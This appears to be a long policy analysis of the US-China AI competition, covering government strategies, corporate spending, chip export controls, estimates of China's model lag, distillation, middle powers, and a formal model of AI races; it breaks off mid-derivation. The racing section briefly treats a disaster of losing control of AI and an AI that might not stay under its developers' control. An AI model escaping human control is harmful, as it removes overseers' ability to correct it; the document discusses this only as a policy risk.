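The Trump administration set out its AI strategy in July 2025 in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins *Winning the Race*. The plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025). That month Trump also signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program, as HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reported. The administration wants to export the "full stack" of chips, models and the software around them.

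Later documents continue this policy. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 is a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In December Trump signed an order to shield companies from differing state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly to comply with. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the American lead to the industry's talent and the government's refusal to regulate it heavily, and promises faster adoption across government and industry.

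These policies would all make sense if AI kept improving without reaching superintelligence, and the export programme would matter even more if progress levelled off.

Trump's words imply a much bolder forecast. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said on 29 September 2026, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Taken literally, this is a bet on a superintelligence that rivals can't copy. The export policy fits that bet badly, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would have good reason to keep its best chips and models at home. The policy and the bet could be compatible if American companies exported only older systems, or if officials thought the revenue would keep those companies ahead.

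The US government's use of the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence of what it expects. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its programmes continued unchanged. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports Marine Corps guidance that the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, so an American document about "Super Intelligence" may concern routine software, such as a program that sorts invoices.

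The administration's new institutions look more like coordinating bodies than a crash programme. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". But according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not be a research laboratory, and its first task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role.

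Washington is also betting that companies can control what they build. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The accord is voluntary, though its text allows that these steps might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation the official response to a run of alarming safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

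In December, company representatives met US officials to discuss the next steps. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, four months after they signed. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, AI could handle tasks twice as long by the committee's first meeting as it could at the signing. This timetable would be much less of a problem if the trend were slower.

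### What American companies are betting

The largest American bet on AI progress is private. In April the four biggest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. That is nearly 200 times the federal spending on non-defence AI research that Segal reports for the 2025 fiscal year. The comparison is rough, since the companies' figure includes buildings and ordinary cloud services, but the government would have to increase its research budget many times over to become the main investor.

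Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributes this spending to American developers' competition to reach AGI first. He cites estimates of a trillion dollars or more for 2027 in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), recorded in June.

Such spending pays off only if customers eventually cover it. If everything the four companies bought for $650 billion lasted five years, they would need $130 billion a year to recover that one year's spending, before covering wages and electricity or making a profit. They could earn some of that even if AI progress stalled, because chips bought for training can also run existing models for customers. But rivals would then have time to catch up and cut prices. The companies are therefore betting both that AI will keep improving and that they will stay far enough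 ahead to charge for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have told investors and the public different things about how fast they want to go. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion of private money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still think it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

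The country shares the risk of these data centres, even though the government hasn't bought them. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House who took part in the Brookings discussion, said the money comes largely from technology companies' existing profits and partly from pension funds. He also said developers have announced far more data centres than they are on course to complete. Announced spending therefore overstates how much Americans have already bet.

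### What China is building

China's main AI policy aims to get AI widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The first deadline was little more than two years away, so officials were presumably counting on models that already existed or would soon. Chan says the plan is meant to integrate AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. He thinks Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive, rather than AGI.

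Chan's *China Is Running Multiple AI Races* (2026), a Brookings commentary, argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, while American companies spend heavily on data centres in pursuit of AGI.

Efficiency matters to Chinese developers because they have fewer chips and less capital than American companies. Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that it would need if it used them all. Developers also store parameters less precisely. Cutting each one from 16 bits to four reduces the memory needed by three-quarters, though some studies find that extreme compression makes models worse. American companies use these methods too, but Chinese companies depend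 on them more.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights to encourage adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Edelman said American companies tell him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them because the models cost 5% as much and the work doesn't need the best one. Closed American models still earn much more money, so downloads measure reach rather than commercial success.

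Embodied AI, which mainly means robots controlled by AI, has the strongest state backing in China. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) report in *Embodied AI* that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. The field is a priority in China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China already makes many of the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need.

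This part of China's strategy depends more on further AI progress than the rest does. The latest AI Index reports that AI-controlled robots still fail at most real household tasks, so factories could mass-produce humanoids that have little practical use. American companies also lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots. If AI stalled now, China's manufacturing advantage would help most with machines that repeat well-defined jobs.

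China's expansion of its electricity supply is a safer bet, because power is useful however AI progresses. The country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their full capacity. Over four years it has added capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

### Does Beijing also want the frontier?

China has aimed for the frontier of AI for years. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. These companies are improving their models at programming and long tasks, which American companies also prize. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large-scale efforts to distil their models. Chan takes these efforts seriously but says they don't fully explain the quality of Chinese models, because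 Chinese researchers also publish genuine innovations.

The chip programme is the most expensive sign of what China is betting on. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, but before 2023 Nvidia alone had at least 90%. Individually, China's AI chips will probably remain well behind Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into larger systems that use more electricity.

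The scale of the chip programme doesn't show what Beijing wants the chips for. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, but so does running AI in hospitals, factories and government offices. American controls would give China a reason to make its own chips in either case. The programme is best understood as a way to keep both uses open, since China could deploy AI widely now and use the chips for frontier training if its leaders decide that AGI matters more than they thought.

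It is also hard to tell how much of China's present approach is a choice and how much is forced by limited resources. Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. US companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to Colin Kahl's Foreign Affairs essay on the supposed AI race. With so small a share, China would probably emphasise efficiency and adoption even if its leaders badly wanted AGI. Chan attributes this emphasis to both industry constraints and official priorities.

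The fact that Chinese companies publish their models favours his view that AGI is not the overriding aim. If China's leaders thought that the next few models might give their owner lasting dominance, they would have a strong reason to stop companies from publishing them. They haven't, which suggests that they don't yet expect this, or that they think Chinese models are too far behind for secrecy to matter. How China uses a large increase in its chip supply would be better evidence. If most of the new chips went into a few enormous training runs, and companies stopped publishing their best weights, the adoption-first account would look doubtful.

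### Is there a race at all?

Chan and Edelman both rejected the idea of a single race, for different reasons. Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but don't share Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. Edelman thought that a race was a real political and economic motive in China, but that American officials mostly used it to justify policies they already favoured. So China can be racing in earnest without aiming for AGI as American laboratories do.

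He considers diffusion the more important contest. A company can reach 100% on every benchmark, he said, without making a product that others can use or want to pay for. He compared AI with 5G mobile networks. The United States built its own 5G network, but US security officials despaired because it relied on hardware made elsewhere. The comparison works best if AI progress levels off, because customers then choose among similar products by price and reliability. We can learn little from it, or from the history of steam and electricity, about a world in which AI speeds up its own development.

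Other critics accuse American companies of promoting the race in their own interest. Transformer traces the companies' argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on AI and called for a trillion-dollar construction programme, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

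These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely fear Chinese dominance, and it discloses that its own main funder also supported think tanks that shaped American policy on China. More tellingly, it reports that successive administrations used the same race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports for fear that China would reach AGI first, and the Trump administration cited competition with China when it loosened rules for AI companies. A government's talk of a race is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how it expects AI to progress.

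Seeing AI as a race can also lead governments to rule out policies before anyone has examined them. Many people in the US government and AI industry won't consider cooperating with China, according to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on science policy and is critical of the administration. The discussion summarised in Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. Without one, a government can't tell whether a slowdown at the frontier means that it has won, lost or should compete on something else.

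### Countries without leading laboratories

Most governments have to decide how to get AI that others make. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) calls countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom "AI middle powers". These countries are rich or capable enough to make real choices, but lack the money, energy and compute to build frontier models alone. The paper identifies three ways for them to secure access to AI.

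| Strategy | Example | When it works | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Align with one superpower | United Kingdom | The superpower reserves its best models for close partners | It cuts off access or demands concessions |
| Deal with both | Malaysia | Markets stay open and systems remain compatible | The world splits into rival blocs |
| Build frontier models at home | France | The country can afford to reach and stay at the frontier | It spends heavily and still ends up second-rate |

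The United Kingdom is aligning itself with the United States while making some public investment of its own. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government promised to expand public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030. It has also sought infrastructure deals with American companies and closer cooperation on regulation. The risk of depending on the United States became clear in December 2025, when Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal because of British food safety standards.

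In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. France supports its own developer, Mistral, although American and Chinese frontier models remain more capable. Europe's strongest position is in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the United States can't quickly build a replacement. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard from Europeans who were very anxious that the US government might one day cut their companies off from American models, and who also feared depending on Chinese ones.

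Malaysia, like much of Southeast Asia, seeks investment and partnerships from both the United States and China. This gives it cheap access to AI without having to develop its own models. But it needs both superpowers to tolerate the arrangement, and they may not if AI becomes more important to their armed forces.

A local data centre protects a country less than it seems to. The government gains some control over its data and over foreign models running there, but it still needs new chips from supply chains that the United States controls, and regular updates from the developer because an old model soon falls behind. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that governments that fail to secure compute early may later accept Chinese-built infrastructure and find it hard to leave.

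### Will most countries be left behind?

Winter-Levy and Leicht fear that other countries will fall behind the United States and China. These two employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers, hold 90% of its computing power and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. Their lead could grow, because companies with more compute can build better models, attract more customers and use the revenue to buy more compute. Other countries would still face job losses, cybercrime and better-armed enemies, but they would have less revenue to pay for the damage and little say over how companies develop the technology.

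How far this goes depends on whether small differences between models matter much in economic competition, and on whether countries can still fast-follow, imitating the frontier cheaply about a year later. Nobody yet knows the answer to either question. At the recent pace, a model a year behind has only an eighth of the leader's time horizon. That may be enough for translating documents, but a company competing to discover drugs might lose to a rival with the newer model.

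A stall would weaken the argument considerably, because any country able to copy the best models within a year would soon catch up. Updates would be less important, so a model running in a national data centre would stay useful for longer. Skill in applying AI would matter more, which would suit Germany's precision engineering, Japanese and South Korean robotics, and India's pharmaceutical research.

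But a stall wouldn't make every country equal. If progress stopped because the next training run cost too much, the countries with the most compute could still serve more customers and might resume training first. If it stopped because AI companies had reached a technical ceiling, other countries could catch up more easily. Poorer countries might still lack the chips and electricity to run models widely. Criminals could also keep using existing AI systems.

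If progress continues, catching up will be expensive. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that allied democracies jointly build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Training models takes less money than running those companies' whole business, and countries could share the cost. But the estimate would soon be too low if the price of staying at the frontier kept rising.

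Governments that don't want to bet on one path for AI progress can specialise in part of the supply chain, one of four approaches in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). Chatham House takes no position on which AGI scenario is most likely. A country can specialise without reaching the frontier, but a stall could still weaken its position. If developers stopped ordering new chips, chip factories would need fewer of ASML's machines, and Europe would lose some of its bargaining power.

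### What each state loses if it is wrong

If AI stalls, American investors lose first, because they have paid for much more compute than existing models may need. Pension funds would share some of the losses. The country's main advantage, the ability to train larger models, would become less valuable, and cheap Chinese models would already be in use abroad. If AI accelerates, the government will have left the most powerful systems with companies that regulate themselves, and may have to take control in an emergency without the expertise to do so.

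China loses less from a stall. Its factories, power stations and trained workers would still be useful, though some of its investment in humanoid robots might not be. Acceleration is the greater danger for Beijing, especially if AI begins to do much of the research. With a tenth of the world's compute, Chinese companies might fall further behind each year, and spreading older models wouldn't give them self-improving systems. Publishing model weights would also have helped foreign competitors.

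Britain has most to lose if AI keeps advancing but its good relations with the United States don't last. Hospitals, banks and public agencies that have come to rely on American models could lose access to them at short notice. If AI progress stalls, Britain might have made concessions for access to models that are no longer much better than free ones.

Rapid progress could leave the European Union with expensive gigafactories and national developers that lag behind the leaders. A stall would give them time to catch up, but it would mostly help competitors elsewhere if European companies were slow to adopt AI. Malaysia risks the least money on frontier development, and so has the least control over it. It could lose access to one or both superpowers' models if they both began to treat AI as a military secret.

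## Do chip export controls make sense if progress slows?

American export controls on AI chips matter most if the next few years decide which country leads in AI, because China is unlikely to match American chips in quality or quantity before 2030. If progress slows, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the sales and influence that American companies lose abroad matter more. The controls would still have some value if progress stalled, because a country needs chips to use AI as well as to develop it.

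### From chip sales to rented computing

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. A year later it revised its rules on chip-making machinery in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around the controls, and BIS has then tightened them.

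The original limit on chips depended partly on how fast they could exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which is computing power relative to a chip's area. It also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch indirect purchases, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese developers then rented chips in foreign data centres, especially in South-East Asia. In a January 2025 discussion, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024.

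In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the aim was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the controls. In 2025 it declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden measure that would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. It also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

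A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the rental route. It requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take a little over four months to do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. The rule therefore allows modest training runs without a licence, but not the runs needed for today's flagship models.

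Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

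### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the best American model was only as good as today's best Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and much less certain.

Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to calculate China's lag for each day since 2023, and treats models within one point of each other as equal. With scores rising 15 points a year, this tolerance shortens the lag by a little under a month. Sudden jumps can also make the lag misleading. If China catches up and an American company then releases a far better model, the lag a week later is only one week, however large the difference in ability.

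Other researchers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the two kinds of comparison give similar results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla published in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who compared results on tests with published questions and tests with secret ones.

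| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 3–6 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, published questions | 4–6 months |
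| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, secret questions | 8–10 months |

The secret tests are probably more reliable, since developers can train for published questions, even unintentionally. A US government study in May found a similarly large gap. Release dates also understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

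Claims that China has caught up often rest on a single release. Chen and Soni (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic*, quote David Sacks, who called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic in June, when Washington was restricting Anthropic's strongest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

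In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on the same index and the best Chinese model 47, and warned that China's lag could grow to nine months. However, the company that runs the index had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' standing.

### Compute and distillation

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculates that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. The growth rates reported earlier imply nearly the same lead. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple its effect, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage equals about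 12 months of progress.

The institute estimates that distillation, training a model on another's outputs, recovers about half of the 13 months, which would explain why the observed lag is close to seven. But the result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. By the same calculation, a fivefold advantage would produce a lag of only seven months, which would account for the observed lag without distillation. The 16-fold figure is more relevant to training because it compares the companies that build the models.

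There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies. By September, Anthropic's count was nearly 200 million. That month the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits a new architecture.

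Nobody has shown how much distillation helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers mostly use other companies' models to process and refine data, which many models can do. It says the likely impact of the campaigns Anthropic described is very mixed.

New safeguards may help settle this. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. But some of the most useful material remains visible, because a coding agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer. A Chinese developer can record them, test the resulting code and train on what works.

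If distillation is worth half a year, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. The first reports, from unnamed sources, point that way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its November date partly because of the safeguards. The November rule had barely taken effect, so it can't explain much of the delay. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

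Later delays will be harder to attribute to one measure because the safeguards and the limits on rented computing will both be in force. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models first. He expects the limits on rented computing to have a major effect on the pretraining runs behind new flagship models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

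### Can China replace American chips?

China's own chips have so far replaced little of what the controls deny it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its large data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, when Epoch AI compared them in November.

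Memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. But these processors need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch thinks that if Huawei used only memory made in China, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The 2024 restriction on memory is therefore probably one of the most effective parts of the controls.

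Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a constraint by 2028 and the weakness of individual Chinese chips to matter more. It thinks Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and probably won't make its own before 2030. Epoch also says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

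### What a seven-month lead is worth

The faster AI improves, the more a given lead matters. If time horizons double every d months, a leader who is m months ahead can handle tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

2^(m/d)

The table applies this to the observed seven-month lag and to the 13-month lag that the Institute for Progress would expect without distillation.

| Pace of progress | 7-month lead | 13-month lead |
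| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 4 months | 3.4 times | 9.5 times |
| Doubling every 8 months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Doubling every 12 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Leader stalls | Gone after 7 months | Gone after 13 months |

Suppose the leader's time horizon is 40 hours. A follower seven months behind has a horizon of about 12 hours if horizons double every four months, and about 27 hours if they double every 12 months. If the leader stalls and the follower keeps improving along the same path, the follower catches up in seven months.

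The table keeps the lag constant in months, an assumption that fits a follower who mainly needs time to copy. Some delay is unavoidable, since even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for another training run, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage of compute works differently. Suppose progress slows to half its speed because effective compute takes twice as long to grow. A 16-fold compute advantage then gives the leader a lead of 26 months instead of 13. But time horizons also double every eight months instead of four, so the leader's models can still complete tasks 9.5 times as long. Controls that keep China short of compute could therefore remain effective in a slowdown, unless models reach a ceiling that more compute cannot raise.

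### Why timing matters so much

The case for controls is strongest if AI reaches a turning point, such as automating AI research, before China can make enough chips. Anthropic expects "transformative AI systems" by 2028 and presents tighter controls as part of how the United States would keep its lead until then. By Epoch's estimates, China would still be far short of chips that year. In that case, a delay of a year or two might cover the whole decisive period. If the turning point came in 2035 instead, the same controls might by then have given China a decade of incentive to build its own chip supply.

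The case for export controls also depends on whether a rival can easily catch up, and why. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them if superintelligence is hard to copy and China is racing towards it. They think controls would be essentially useless if China could catch up easily because it had its own alternative to American chips, but could still delay China if it were catching up through theft or distillation.

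Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. The 2025 Hindustan Times opinion article *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* claimed that Huawei was quickly filling the gap left by American suppliers and that Washington was surrendering control of world demand. Epoch's estimates for 2026 contradict the first claim, but the controls do give Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors they expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on those chips. American rules thus deny Chinese chipmakers equipment while guaranteeing them customers. The lack of equipment matters more for the next few years, but the guaranteed customers could matter more over 15 years.

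Slow progress also makes customers in other countries more important. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called global adoption "far more relevant" than model scores. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries where the United States also wants to sell its technology. American companies operating there can avoid the requirement if they report on their chips. Local companies, however, might buy from a Chinese supplier rather than wait for a licence, although Huawei has few chips to spare for export for now.

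### Chips for using AI

Supporters of controls can reply that chips limit how widely a country can use AI, even if models stop improving. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the model ranked near the top of world leaderboards, but the company soon acknowledged complaints that it was extremely slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* attributes usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese companies to the chip shortage. If progress stalled, China could have models as good as America's and still lack the chips to carry out its AI Plus plan, which requires AI in every factory and hospital.

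China would probably find this shortage easier to overcome than a shortage of chips for training. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's newest chip does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Epoch calculates that the two may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can run a model. Huawei's problem would then be making enough chips rather than making them competitive.

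Better software would reduce the shortage too. Suppose the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls by two-thirds each year. China, with about a fifth of America's compute, could then serve as many users in a year and a half as the United States does today. America could still serve five times as many users as China, but the extra capacity would be worth less once most people and companies had the AI services they wanted.

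Some uses need few advanced chips. The founder of a Chinese education company told AFP that the November restrictions had had minimal effect on companies that build applications, since few of them train their own models. Controls also do little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, foreign companies can run the model on American chips they are free to buy.

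## Does not knowing make rivals race harder?

Uncertainty about AI progress can make rivals race harder, but it can also give them reasons to hold back. A small chance of a decisive breakthrough justifies racing only if the winner would keep its lead, the race wouldn't make a disaster much more likely, and the rival is racing too. In formal models of such races, competitors take the fewest risks when they don't know who is ahead, and the most when they know they are close and a small lead decides the outcome.

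### Racing on a small chance

A government may doubt that superintelligence is near and still race for it, much as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. Its expected gain from racing is

p × (g × V − r × D) − C

Here p is the chance that a decisive breakthrough is within reach, g is how much racing raises the country's chance of reaching it first, and V is the value of being first instead of second. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, by r. D is the damage from that disaster, and C is the cost of racing.

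Suppose p is only 5%, racing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, winning is worth $200 trillion (V), and racing costs $1 trillion. The expected benefit, leaving disasters aside, is 0.05 × 0.2 × $200 trillion, or $2 trillion, which is twice the cost. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", which amounts to claiming that V is enormous.

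The argument is much weaker if the lead is short-lived. The $200 trillion might represent 20 years of dominance worth $10 trillion a year. If the rival copied the breakthrough after one year, the expected benefit would be only $100 billion, a tenth of the cost. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

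Now suppose that racing raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, and that a disaster would cost $400 trillion. The expected damage then cancels the expected benefit, whatever p is, because both the prize and the disaster depend on the breakthrough being possible. Bauschard makes the related point that an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength might not stay under American control.

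If the rival isn't racing, the country would probably get there first anyway. Racing might then raise its chance of winning by only five percentage points. The expected benefit would be $500 billion, half the cost. Experts disagree about whether China is racing to the frontier, and if it isn't, an American crash programme might persuade it to start. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

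### When the most capable team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

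A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how widely teams differ in capability. When μ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

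s = μ / (e × n)

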